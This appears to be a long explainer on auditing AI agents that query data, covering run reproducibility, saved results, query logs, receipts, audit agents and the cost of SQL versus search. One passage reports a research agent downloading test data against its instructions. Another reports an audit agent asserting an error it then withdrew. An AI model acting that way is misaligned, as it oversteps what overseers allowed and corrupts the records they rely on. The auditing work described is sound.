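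In a small test of 20 questions, each run five times at temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same steps every time. GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences of steps per question, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. A low temperature therefore makes some models much more repeatable, but a company would have to test its own model.

An auditor can treat disagreement between runs as a warning but shouldn't treat agreement as confirmation, because a repeated answer can still be wrong. In Mehta's main test, the models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when they took at most two different sequences of steps across runs, and 41% to 65% when they took four or more. But on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, they took nearly the same steps each time and the majority answer was still wrong.

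To test whether an agent gives the same answer from the same data, an auditor has to keep the data fixed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes calling a live tool again, when the data may have changed, from rerunning the agent with the tool's saved responses. Saved responses work only while the agent sends the same requests as before. If it writes a new query, the auditor needs a snapshot of the data to run it on.

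### Reusing completed steps

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose a way to keep results stable without making the model repeat itself. They call it execution lineage. A developer divides the work into steps and declares which earlier results each step may use. The software saves each step's output and gives the step an identity:

```
identity = hash(definition of the step,
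                its inputs,
                identities of the steps it depends on)
```

A hash is a short code computed from data, like the checksum above. If a step's identity hasn't changed, the software reuses the saved output. Otherwise, it reruns that step and any later steps that depend on it.

In the shop example, one step could run the SQL query and another could write a sentence about the total. If a manager changes only the style of the report, the software reruns the writing step and reuses the saved total of 100. The query step's inputs have to include the version of the data as well as the SQL text. Otherwise, the step's identity stays the same when o2's amount changes, and the software keeps returning 100 when the current total is 105.

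Rosen and Rosen tested the idea with GPT-5.2 on a memo about expanding a health system's remote appointments. They compared it with two ordinary agents. Both agents received the old memo and the current sources, and one was also told what had changed. Each system did each task three times.

In one task, the only new information was about staff recruitment, which had no bearing on the memo. Execution lineage left the memo unchanged in all three runs, while the ordinary agents rewrote it every time. The agent that hadn't been told about the change added recruitment material in two of its three runs, and the agent that had been told added it in all three.

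In the other task, somebody added a rule that the expansion must not increase the budget in its first year. All the systems put the rule in the final memo, but only execution lineage also updated the implementation plan and left the earlier evidence unchanged. It scored 1.0 for consistency between the documents, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary agents. It was slower on this task, at 74 seconds compared with 31 to 39.

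The exact match in the recruitment task comes from reusing a saved file, so it doesn't show whether the model would write the same memo again. In the comparison, execution lineage also had a map of the dependencies, which the other agents lacked. Rosen and Rosen, who work at the software company ThruWire, acknowledge that better-designed ordinary agents might narrow the gap and that a mistake in the declared dependencies would weaken the method. Three runs of two tasks show how the method works, but they are too few to establish how reliable it would be elsewhere.

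An auditor could still learn a lot from such a record because it identifies the exact input and output of every step, but it wouldn't show which parts of the input the model relied on.

### Keeping every result instead

If a company saves everything the agent received, an auditor may not need to repeat the access. The saved result shows that the database returned 100. Saving results works for all four interfaces and doesn't require the company to preserve old indexes or embedding models. It is probably the most practical option for free-form retrieval, since an auditor usually cares more about which passages the agent read than about whether the search would find them again.

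Agents often receive little enough data that a company can save a copy of every result. If a tool limits each response to 250 kilobytes, as Snowflake's does, an agent that runs a dozen queries to answer a question receives at most 3 megabytes. At a thousand questions a day, the copies would take up at most about 1.1 terabytes a year, which most companies could easily afford to store. With Google Cloud's limit of 10 megabytes, the maximum would be about 44 terabytes. Storage is the usual objection to saving copies, and it is a good one for researchers who download large datasets. *Identification of Reproducible Subsets for Data Citation* argues that saving a separate copy of every subset doesn't scale as data grows, and recommends storing the queries instead.

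A saved result is also less useful when the query was wrong. Suppose the log contains the plain join and the saved result is 140. The auditor can see the mistake in the SQL but needs the original tables to learn that the right answer that day was 100. With a versioned database, the auditor can run the corrected query on the old data. The auditor can also rerun the original query, in case the agent's operator altered or lost the saved result.

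Privacy is a more serious problem than storage, because the saved results are outside the database's access rules. If an agent retrieves salaries for a manager who may see them, anyone who can open the audit archive may be able to see them too. When a customer asks the company to delete their data, the company may have to search every saved result for it. Versioned tables also keep old values, but in one place, where the database can still enforce row-level security.

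Rauber and Parsons allow old data to be deleted and accept that some queries will then no longer give the same result. They also say a system doesn't have to store every query, so a company could save results only for decisions it might have to justify later. For the rest, it could keep the query and a checksum of the result. The checksum hides a long list of rows fairly well, but not a single salary, because anyone who has it could try every plausible amount until one matched. A keyed checksum, which nobody can compute without a secret key, prevents this.

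## Do better records lead to better audits?

Saved queries and results only help if somebody examines them and knows what to look for. Database researchers have built tools for this since at least 2004, often with medical records in mind, and hospitals have long reviewed who opened which record. Both are useful guides to what an auditor could do with an agent's records.

### Finding the queries that used a record

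*Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database* (Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of Alice, who has a blood test and then starts to receive advertisements for a diabetes test. She suspects the company that did her blood test disclosed her information. To find out, the company's auditor has to identify every past query that used her record.

Their system, built at IBM, logs the text of each query along with the time, the user, the purpose and the recipient of the data. It also keeps old versions of every row. The auditor describes the data in question in a language close to SQL. For the shop, an audit of who used the amount of order o1 could look like this:

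```
DURING 1 December TO 2 December
AUDIT amount
FROM orders
WHERE order_id = 'o1'
```

The software first discards logged queries that can't be relevant, such as those that don't reference the amount column. It then checks each remaining query against the data as it was when the query ran. It flags the query if row o1 was "indispensable", which roughly means that deleting the row would have changed the result.

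The software would flag the query for the value of North's refunded orders, because o1 contributes 40 to the total. It wouldn't flag the same query for South, which reads the same columns but doesn't use o1. pgAudit would list the same tables for both queries.

Order o3 is worth 50, exactly the average, so deleting it would leave the average unchanged even though the query used it. The software therefore removes sums and averages from a query before applying the test.

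Agrawal and colleagues also explain why an auditor needs more than a query's saved results. Suppose somebody asks for the addresses of all patients treated for diabetes. The result contains only addresses, but the person who ran the query has learned that everyone on the list has diabetes. An auditor can't tell this without the query's condition. That is a good argument for formal queries, because software can test the condition against each patient's record.

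The system adds almost no overhead to reading data, since it only has to log the query. Changes take longer because the database also has to save the old versions. In tests, updating a single row took three to four times as long as usual, and updating a whole table took about ten times as long. Finding the queries that had used one record took a fraction of a second, but each of these audits had only one query to check. Agrawal and colleagues had wanted a real query log but couldn't get one.

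Together, the two salary totals reveal Cara's salary, but an audit of it would flag only the first because the system judges each query separately.

A more ordinary problem is that agents may read more data than they need. If the shop's agent fetches the whole orders table to answer a question about South, an audit of any order, including o1, will flag that query. An agent that explores the data with a dozen queries could produce many such flags. This kind of audit works well only if queries are narrow, which requiring SQL doesn't ensure.

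### Looking for a reason behind each access

An auditor can also start from the log and ask whether each access had a legitimate reason. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, tried this at the University of Michigan Health System, whose log recorded the time, employee, patient and action, but not the reason. Hospitals often give staff wide access because blocking a doctor could harm a patient, so they rely on the log to catch misuse afterwards.

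Fabbri and LeFevre noticed that the reason an employee opened a patient's record is usually somewhere else in the database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. They wrote such explanations as SQL queries that search for a chain of links from the patient to the employee. A longer chain might go from Alice to her appointment with Dr Dave, then to a nurse who works with him.

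The researchers tested the method on a week of data, in which 12,000 employees accessed the records of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. Simple explanations covered 90% of the accesses, but most of these were repeats, where the same employee had opened the same record before. Appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first-time accesses, largely because the hospital books appointments with doctors and not with nurses. The researchers then used the log to infer which employees worked together. With these groups added, the method explained more than 94% of all accesses on the day they tested.

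Counting repeat accesses as explained is a weakness, because an employee who looks up a neighbour twice would have an explanation for the second time. An explanation is also only a possible reason for an access. To look for false explanations, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed in an equal number of fake accesses that paired employees and patients at random. With the broad groups they preferred, more than 90% of the first-time accesses that the method explained were real. But real snoopers don't choose patients at random. If an employee looks up a co-worker treated in the same department, the access could easily have a plausible explanation.

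At that rate, up to 270,000 accesses a week would still be unexplained. That is well below 4.5 million, but far too many for people to investigate one by one.

The approach could suit agents quite well, because an agent normally works on an assigned task. The shop could require every lookup of a customer's order to match an open support request from that customer, and investigate any that didn't. However, the hospital's log records the patient each time, and an SQL log doesn't record the rows that a query used. A fixed function that looks up one order would put the order number in the log. With free-form SQL, the shop would first need something like Agrawal and colleagues' system to work out which orders each query used.

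### What hospital reviews miss

Hospitals now use software for some of the work of auditing access to patient records. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes a program that combines personnel data with record activity to flag employees who look up co-workers, relatives, neighbours or VIPs. According to HIPAA Journal, monitoring at one large academic medical centre flagged 444 instances over seven months in 2018.

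Hospitals fail to detect other misuse. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario describes a hospital that learned a radiologist had looked at records improperly only because his sister-in-law complained to another hospital. The investigator found that the hospital hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised use, and that its systems hadn't been built with privacy audits in mind. TechTarget's *Insider threats* reports that a New York hospital notified about 13,000 patients in 2021 after a night-shift employee improperly accessed records. Because so many patients were affected, the hospital probably didn't notice straight away.

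Volume is part of the problem. HIT Consultant reports that an average hospital generates 60 million auditable events a month and reviews 1,000 of them by hand, or one in 60,000. These are rough figures from a trade publication, but even a much higher review rate would leave nearly all events unread. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a summary of a commercial version of Fabbri's approach, advertises that the product filters out 95% to 99% of accesses. At 60 million events a month, filtering out 99% would still leave 600,000 to review.

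Staff may also be unable to use the logs they have. *Big brother or big opportunity* (2025), a study at 16 organisations, found that all the major record systems had audit-log data, but participants had limited access to it and little training. The study looked at using the data in general, not specifically at catching snoopers. Still, a company that starts logging every query its agents send could easily have the same problem.

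### Which user, which agent and which purpose

A hospital log at least names the employee. Suppose the shop has a support agent and a reporting agent that share one database login, and a developer also knows the password. If the login reads the payroll table at 02:13, the log can contain the complete SQL and still not show which of the three was responsible. Even with separate logins, an auditor would need several other records:

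| What the auditor wants to know | What an ordinary query log contains | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | A database login | The company's sign-in system |
| Which agent ran? | A name that the program gave itself | A register of agents, models and instructions |
| For what purpose? | Nothing | The support request or task |
| Where did the data go next? | Nothing | The transcript, and logs of emails and files sent |

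These records need a common identifier. The software that runs the agent could create one for each task and add it to every query as a comment:

```sql
/* run=7f3a step=4 */
SELECT SUM(o.amount) FROM orders AS o WHERE ...
```

PostgreSQL ignores the comment when it runs the query but includes it in the statement log. The transcript would store the same run and step numbers next to the manager's question and the returned 100. An auditor could then trace the manager's report to the exact statement, or trace a suspicious statement back to whoever asked for it. The agent's software should add the comment after the model has written the query, because the model could omit it or copy an old one.

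Comparing the two records is also useful. If a query is in the log but not in any transcript, someone may have used the login outside the agent. If a query is only in the transcript, logging may have been off, or the request may have reached the data another way.

A search service or file store can record the same identifier, so attribution doesn't depend on SQL. The purpose of a query is harder to record. In Agrawal and colleagues' system, it comes from the application that sends the query, which works if each application has a fairly fixed purpose. A general agent may answer a refund question and then draft a marketing email, so the shop would have to take the purpose from the task a person approved, not from the agent's statement.

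### Tying an answer to its record

An identifier helps people find matching records, but it offers little protection if someone swaps their contents. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that answer questions from documents. They wrongly combined genuine pieces of different records, for example by attaching one answer's claim to another answer's evidence, though each piece was still valid on its own. Checking the citation and the activity log separately caught only 18% of the swapped claims, and adding a shared run number raised this to 23%.

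Their solution is a receipt for each claim. It identifies the claim's exact position in the answer, the source passage, the version of the source, and the steps the agent took up to that point. A hash of this information changes if anyone replaces any part of it. The receipts exposed 99% of the swapped claims and 1,275 of the 1,280 attacks of all types. Creating and checking a receipt took about two milliseconds, while rerunning the agent as an extra check took about 17 seconds.

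A receipt can be valid even when the answer is wrong. In one test, the software answered each of 128 questions with the title of the top-ranked document. Every receipt was valid, but only 10 of the titles matched the correct answer. In another test, the checks rejected all 144 receipts that the researchers had tampered with. However, a simple rule that used shared words to judge whether a passage supports a claim accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it.

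On 384 pairs of claims and passages, a rule that also looks for conflicting details wrongly accepted 7% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32% for the shared-words rule. So software can check quite reliably that a record is intact, but it still makes mistakes about whether the evidence supports the claim.

Hu and colleagues also assume that the software making the record is honest. A company that controls this software could leave out a step before it computes the hash. This is a good reason to have a query log as well, provided somebody other than the agent's operator keeps it.

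The study compared different receipts and different rules for when the agent should stop searching. It didn't compare SQL with document search, so it doesn't show whether formal queries would have made the audit easier.

### Using an agent as the auditor

An agent could read far more of a log than a person can. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system in which one agent directs others that write code, analyse data and search the web. The system saves every request and reply, and keeps earlier versions of the code and data. A separate audit agent can search these records and answer a scientist's questions.

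To test whether saved records help an auditor, the researchers took 50 claims from one of the system's own reports, on classifying stars, and made 25 of them false. Some changes inflated a number, while others removed a warning or misdescribed a method. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol scored an F1 of 0.965 when it had the saved records and 0.268 when it had only the report. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.67, so without the records the auditor probably called few claims false.

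The same auditor did less well with the records of two other systems, even though those records often contained the evidence. In one case, a report claimed that 58.7% of the stars had a certain type of data, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary only pointed to another file. This suggests that a record's organisation matters as well as its completeness. The comparison isn't perfect, since each system's claims came from its own report and some were probably harder to check. DiscoveryAgent kept its lead when the researchers adjusted for difficulty, although they relied on language models to rate how hard each claim was to check.

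In a second experiment, eight people had an hour to find mistakes in a research paper with 36 planted errors:

| | Paper and code only | Paper, code, saved records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but the better records may not have caused it. The first group had no saved records and wasn't allowed to use any AI tools. An ordinary AI assistant with only the paper and code might have found many of the same errors. The group with the audit agent still missed about 90% of the planted errors. Some of the other problems participants reported may have been real, since nobody had checked that the paper was otherwise correct.

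The audit agent also found a mistake that nobody had planted. During a protein-prediction project, the research system had downloaded the test data against its instructions. The audit agent traced the predictions back to the download and identified the round of work in which it happened. The team then returned to an earlier saved state, blocked the source and repeated the later work. This is a small piece of evidence, but an audit of data access should be able to trace mistakes like this one.

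Audit agents need checking too. In one session, an agent claimed to have found a numerical error, then withdrew the claim when a participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

This study doesn't isolate the effect of the query interface either. The directing agent sends its requests in natural language, so the results suggest that natural-language tool calls can be auditable if the system also saves the code and data behind each reply. To find out whether formal queries help, researchers would need to give the same agent the same questions through different interfaces, keep equally complete records, and compare how many errors auditors find.

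### What the law requires

US health privacy rules, as quoted by HIPAA Journal, require organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic health information, and to regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports. The quoted rules don't mention SQL or any other query language, so a hospital could use an agent that searches documents as long as the hospital records and reviews the activity.

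Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months in most cases. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

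The Act doesn't require a query language either. Its most specific logging rules are for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, which must record which reference database they searched. The shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. A recruitment agent probably would, but it could read CVs as ordinary files if the system kept suitable logs.

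## What formal queries cost in accuracy, tokens and reach

These rules leave the choice of interface open, so companies will also weigh the drawbacks of formal queries, which depend mainly on whether the data is already in tables. If it isn't, somebody has to build the tables or the agent has to read text.

### SQL and a shell on the same records

Goyal (2026), in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, compared three agents on a collection of GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed code changes). One agent could query a SQLite database. Another had a shell and the same records as JSON files, a text format with labelled fields. The third could only search and read files. An easy question asked how many open issues mention "security", and a harder one asked for bugs that a later pull request claimed to fix. These were the first results:

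| | SQL | Shell | Basic file tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 52.7% | 63.0% |
| Average tokens | about 156,000 | about 1.06 million | about 1.28 million |
| Cost | $0.51 | $3.34 | $3.89 |
| Time | 45 seconds | 401 seconds | 126 seconds |

Dividing cost by accuracy gives about $0.51 per correct answer with SQL and more than $6 with either of the other agents. A database can count the matching records and return one number, whereas an agent that searches files often has to read a lot of text to get the same count. The shell agent wrote elaborate commands that chained several programs together, but they didn't make it more accurate.

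Part of the gap came from faults in the tools and the test. Commands in the shell program, Vercel's just-bash, timed out after ten seconds because it was checking 68,000 files. The shell agent also started without a description of how the JSON files were laid out, and adding one helped but didn't close the gap. A fault in loading the data made some counts off by one.

Five of the expected answers were ambiguous or wrong, and the shell agent sometimes lost marks for finding valid results that those answers omitted. The SQL agent's perfect score therefore looks odd, since it must have matched the faulty answers too, perhaps because they came from similar SQL. After the fixes, the gap "narrowed significantly", so the table probably overstates SQL's advantage in accuracy.

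Goyal works for Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI systems. Vercel, which had rebuilt its d0 agent around a shell, helped with the debugging and published Goyal's results on its site even though the results didn't favour the shell. Vercel's involvement makes the general result more believable, but the result still comes from a single dataset with clear fields.

Goyal then gave an agent both the database and the shell, and it checked its SQL results by searching the files with grep. This agent consistently reached 100% accuracy, while the SQL agent occasionally made mistakes. Using both tools took about twice as many tokens as SQL alone, but less than a third as many as the shell agent used.

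In the shop example, a check like this could catch the wrong total of 140, because an agent that opened the refund files would see two refunds for o1. It wouldn't catch an amount that was recorded wrongly, because the files and the database contain the same records. The check would appear only in the transcript, because grep doesn't query the database.

### When every agent can use SQL

Most companies wouldn't take SQL away from an agent that has a shell. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *SynthCorp*, tested this more realistic choice at Google. They generated the data of seven imaginary businesses by simulating events such as daily sales and changes of policy. Each business has database tables, documents and a catalogue of business terms. Of the 256 questions, 80% need both SQL and something from the documents or the catalogue. In every setting, the model had to submit an SQL query,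 which software ran and marked. Claude Opus 5.5 had these scores:

| What the model could use | Correct |
|---|---|
| Table definitions, in a single attempt | 54.6% |
| Table definitions and the best-matching document, in a single attempt | 71.2% |
| Search tools and SQL, over many steps | 86.6% |
| Files, a shell and SQL, over many steps | 88.8% |

The low score in the first row comes from rules that the tables don't contain. One question asks for a bank's districts ranked by "Net Deposit Inflow". According to the codebook, this means credits minus debits, excluding loans and interest, and regular transfers have no code. An SQL condition that excludes the loan code also drops rows with no code, unless the query handles them separately. Without the codebook, a model could easily write a valid query that computes a different quantity.

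The two settings with many steps differed in accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. But the agent with a shell used 226,000 input tokens per correct answer, compared with 102,000 for the agent with search tools. The search tools returned results in pages of ten, while shell commands often returned whole documents. Gemma 4, a small open model, was also more accurate with the search tools, at 54.6% compared with 47.1%. Opus was more accurate with files in one business with only five documents, scoring 94.0% compared with 78.6% with the search tools.

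If an agent already has SQL, giving it narrow search tools instead of a shell seems to save money without losing much accuracy. Zhang and colleagues didn't test an agent without SQL, so we can't tell from their results how much SQL contributed.

Some failures had little to do with the interface. One question asked how many customers of a coffee chain were Bronze members on 21 August. The chain had changed members' levels on 26 August and overwritten the old ones in the main table, but a history table still had them. Opus used the main table in all 12 runs and answered 880 instead of 826. The benchmark's reference query had the same error at first. Versioned data therefore helps only if the agent queries it.

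### What SQL costs before the final query

An agent that writes SQL also has to find the right tables. *AgentSM* (2026) found that a standard coding agent spent most of its steps on a text-to-SQL benchmark examining schemas instead of writing or checking queries. Its system lets an agent reuse organised records of earlier explorations, which improved accuracy by more than 20%.

Putting the whole schema in the prompt avoids the search but can use many tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' largest business, which had about 1,400 tables, the prompt for Opus was 157,000 tokens long. A company can instead keep the schema in files and let the agent search them, but the file format can affect how many searches the agent needs. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) tested TOON, a compact format that models have probably rarely seen in training. In the worst case, a model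 needed 16 grep searches for one question because it kept guessing patterns from more familiar formats. It needed three for the same question in YAML, a common format.

SQL can be cheap when the database is well defined. Karamzade and Fox (2026), in *LuthorSQL*, ran Claude Opus 5.5 as an SQL agent on 796 questions from the BIRD benchmark, and it answered 77.26% correctly at about two cents per question. Harder data can cost much more. On the Data Agent Benchmark, the total bills for three of the agents that Ma and colleagues tested ranged from $294 to $705, and the most expensive of the three was the least accurate.

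Allowing only part of SQL could make queries easier to check, but it would make some questions impossible to express. Karamzade and Fox have a small local model write plans in a restricted grammar, which a compiler turns into SQL. The grammar covers 84.6% of BIRD's reference queries. The remaining 15% or so are one reason they pair the small model with an agent that writes ordinary SQL.

### Numbers and facts in documents

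All the tests so far had a database to query. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) contains 133 questions about an archive of US Treasury bulletins from 1939 onwards, which nobody had put into database tables. The archive has 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. A typical question asks for the inflation-adjusted difference between national defence spending in 1940 and 1953, with each year's total added up from monthly figures. If those figures were in a table, a short SQL query could do most of this.

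The researchers, at Databricks, first converted the documents to text. They then gave the same agent different ways to search them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly:

| | File search | Embedding search | Embedding search with added context | File search and embedding search with added context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.1% | 39.1% | 49.6% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 45.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |
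| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.9% | 26.3% | 33.8% | 45.1% |

Embedding search was on average 27% worse than file search in relative terms. The researchers had split the documents into passages, so a passage could contain numbers from a table without the headings needed to interpret them. When they added the document's name, date and table titles to each passage, embedding search improved by 21%.

Embedding search also cost more because the agents kept searching. With Claude Opus 4.6, it cost $19.60 per question, compared with $8.61 for file search. These estimates exclude providers' discounts for repeated input, so actual bills would be lower.

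The scores date from March 2026, and newer models would probably do better. The benchmark is also difficult by design, because the researchers left out questions that two leading agents had both answered correctly. *AGORA* (2026) notes that all the documents come from a single source, which limits the range of subjects and file formats. People also struggled with the archive. Three people who had helped create the benchmark averaged 34.6% on 30 questions from a larger set that included easier ones, compared with 50.0% for three agents.

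When an agent looks up plain facts in text, the harness (the software that runs the model's tools and passes it the search results) can matter as much as the search method. Sen and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness on 116 questions about long chat histories. When search results went straight to the model, grep beat embedding search in all ten, by between 1.7 percentage points (two questions) and 23.3 points.

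When the harness wrote the results to a file that the model had to open, embedding search did better in five of the ten comparisons. With the same grep search, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, a larger change than any between grep and embedding search. A company could lose more accuracy through a small change in how its software delivers search results than through its choice of search method.

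The results are also less clear than grep's ten wins out of ten suggest. In one harness, every run began with 15 results from embedding search, so the grep agent there wasn't relying on grep alone. The study also reports two scores for what seems to be the same test. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, using grep on the full histories, scored 76.7% in one table and 94.0% in another. That difference is larger than eight of grep's ten leads over embedding search.

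Ordinary keyword search can beat both of these methods. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, generated about 500,000 emails, messages, tickets and other documents for an imaginary company and asked 500 questions:

| | Keyword search (BM25) | Shell agent | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.8% | 60.6% | 51.4% |
| Share of the expected facts found | 56.0% | 61.1% | 42.9% |
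| Irrelevant documents retrieved per question | 9.0 | 2.0 | 9.3 |

Embedding search came last even on questions that shared few words with the relevant document, which should have favoured it. The shell agent retrieved far fewer irrelevant documents, which would save an auditor some reading, but it could take up to ten minutes per question. A language model wrote all the documents, so the ranking might differ with a real company's documents.

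None of these three studies included an agent that could query the same information with SQL. They also tested few questions that require reading a large part of a collection, such as how many customers complained about damaged goods last year. Sun and colleagues leave such questions for future work. An agent that reads only the ten best matches can't count hundreds of complaints, and one that reads every email will use many tokens.

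### Turning text into tables

A company could extract the facts from its documents once and then let agents query them with SQL. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues give some idea of what extraction costs. Converting the whole archive from PDFs into structured text cost $178 with Databricks' software, or about a fifth of a cent per page, and $2,670 with a rival product.

The conversion made a large difference to agents that had been reading the original PDFs:

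| | Correct, original PDFs | Correct, converted text | Cost per question, original PDFs | Cost per question, converted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | $1.79 | $1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | $4.55 | $5.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 29.3% | $6.21 | $1.61 |

At these prices, Databricks' conversion would pay for itself after about 40 questions with Gemini and about 340 with GPT-5.4. With Opus, it wouldn't save money, but answers would be more accurate and take about five minutes instead of 31.

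In a separate comparison, agents' scores varied widely with the software that supplied the text. They averaged 50.4% with Databricks' software, 38.4% with the open-source program Docling and 31.1% with the $2,670 product. Databricks ran this comparison itself, so other companies should test the products on their own documents.

Conversion can also introduce wrong numbers. In one of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' examples, the converted version of a single table from February 1950 has two errors, and they report that conversion errors affected even the agents that used text from Databricks' software. The risk grows when a query combines many values. The question about defence spending needs 24 monthly figures. If one figure in a hundred is wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 24 is wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. With one error in a thousand, it is about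 2%. The SQL would look normal in either case, so an auditor could find the mistake only if each row also recorded the page it came from.

Extraction can also lose context. The Treasury often revises its figures, so the bulletins for September and December 2013 give different values for the same months. A table must either drop one of the values or add a column for the date of the bulletin, in which case the agent has to know which value to use. The conversion also left out charts and sometimes lost footnotes.

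Tables also need upkeep. One of Zhang and colleagues' simulated businesses, a coffee shop, adds a column for milk type on the third day and leaves it empty in earlier rows. A query for oat-milk drinks over the full two weeks will miss any from the first two days. The same thing happens when a company starts extracting a new fact from its documents but doesn't reprocess the old ones.

Nobody can foresee every question, either. Suppose the shop's software reads refund emails and files each one under "damaged", "late", "wrong item" or "other". If the manager later asks how many customers blamed the courier, the table won't contain the answer, and somebody has to go back to the emails. Developers of fixed functions have the same problem. Ang and colleagues' agents design their own tables, which saves work, but they still have to decide what to keep before anyone asks the question.

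Opsahl-Ong and colleagues went no further than structured text and didn't measure the cost of designing tables for the archive, checking the extracted numbers and adding each new bulletin. That cost could easily exceed the $178.

### Queries in which a model makes the decision

The shop could instead keep the emails as text in a database column and put the judgement inside the query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
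FROM emails
WHERE sent_on >= '2026-11-01'
  AND ai_filter(body, 'The customer says the item arrived damaged');
```

Here `ai_filter` stands for a semantic operator. The database finds the emails sent since 1 November, gives each one to a language model with the statement, and counts those for which the model answers yes. Research systems such as LOTUS and Palimpzest offer such operators, and some commercial data warehouses have similar SQL functions.

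The query is still written in a formal language, so software can check it against the user's permissions. But SQL doesn't define what counts as "damaged". If a customer writes that the box was crushed but the mug inside survived, the model has to classify the email. A different model, or the same one on another day, might count 14 emails instead of 12, even though the query and the data are identical.

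The number of tokens the model reads depends on how many rows reach it. If the shop has 10,000 emails of 300 tokens each, the model has to read 3 million tokens to check them all. If only 400 were sent since 1 November, and the database applies the date condition first, the model reads 120,000 tokens. This is a small amount for one question, but an agent that tries a dozen variations could reread the same emails each time unless the software saves the results.

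To audit such a query, the company would have to save the model's version, its full instructions and its decision on each email. An auditor could then check the decisions on 50 of the emails by hand. The query is better in one respect than letting an agent read the emails freely, because it applies one written criterion to every email and produces a separate decision for each. An agent reading freely might never write its criterion down.

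### Embedding search inside SQL

Delmas (2026), in *FLEXVEC*, describes a way to put embedding search inside an SQL query. Delmas, an independent researcher, built it for a history of AI coding sessions with 240,000 passages. The shop could use the same approach to find emails about damage:

```sql
SELECT v.id, v.score, e.body
FROM vec_ops('similar:item arrived damaged',
             'SELECT id FROM emails
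              WHERE sent_on >= ''2026-11-01''') v
JOIN emails e ON v.id = e.id
ORDER BY v.score DESC LIMIT 5;
```

The software handles this in three steps:

1. It runs the inner query, which selects the emails sent since 1 November.
2. It compares the embedding of "item arrived damaged" with the embedding of each selected email and saves the best 500 in a temporary table.
3. It replaces `vec_ops` with that table and lets SQLite run the rest as ordinary SQL.

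Results depend on whether the software filters passages before or after selecting the closest matches, as they do when a search filters documents by permission. One agent searched for only a certain type of message, which made up 3,961 of the 240,000 passages. When the software picked the 200 closest passages first and then filtered by type, it returned one result. When it filtered first, it could return any of the 3,961.

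The agent can also push unwanted topics down the ranking. In Delmas's example, an agent searched for "how the system works", and the top five results were all about topics such as taglines and page design. The agent then added two "suppress" instructions, one for marketing and one for documentation. For each instruction, the software subtracts half of a passage's similarity to the unwanted topic from that passage's score. The new top five were about the system itself, and none had been among the original top results.

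An auditor learns more from this query than from an ordinary embedding search because the query shows which passages were eligible, what the agent searched for and which topics it ranked lower. But similarity to "item arrived damaged" still depends on the embedding model, and the auditor can't tell from the query whether ranking those topics lower also moved relevant passages down.

Repeating the search should be fairly easy if the company keeps the same data, embedding model and settings, because the software doesn't use an approximate index.

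On a desktop computer, the whole query took 19 milliseconds on 240,000 passages and 82 milliseconds on a million. About 10% of the agents' queries contained SQL errors at first, and better schema documentation reduced this to 4%. Delmas hasn't yet compared the quality of the results with other search systems. The software finds its special functions by matching patterns in the text instead of fully parsing the SQL. A company that checks queries before running them would need a parser that also reads the inner query, because an ordinary SQL parser would treat it as text.

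### What the agent reads before it writes the SQL

Even if the query is ordinary SQL, the agent may have used free-form retrieval to write it. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, describe an agent that answers employees' questions from 70,000 datasets. Many of the tables look alike, but only some include logged-out users, so the agent needs more than column names to choose between them.

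Every day, software collects information about how people use each table, descriptions written by experts, and notes that OpenAI's Codex produces by reading the code behind the table. It converts all of this into embeddings, which the agent searches for the most relevant information before it writes SQL to answer an employee's question. The agent can also search company messages and documents, and it saves corrections for later use.

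These sources seem to make a large difference. The agent once worked for more than 22 minutes on a question about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator, but with saved corrections it took 82 seconds. In another case, an employee asked why use of a feature had fallen in December, and the agent explained that a fault had caused the company to undercount that use since 13 November. A query on the usage table alone would probably have shown only the fall. OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for the agent in this account, so these are only examples.

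An ordinary query log would contain the agent's SQL but none of the notes it read first. Suppose a note wrongly says that a table leaves out users who weren't logged in. The agent picks that table and reports too many users. The query is valid, the employee has permission to run it, and running it again gives the same number. To find the cause, an auditor would need the note as it stood that day. A wrong correction could do more damage because employees can save corrections for everyone, so one mistake might affect many later answers.

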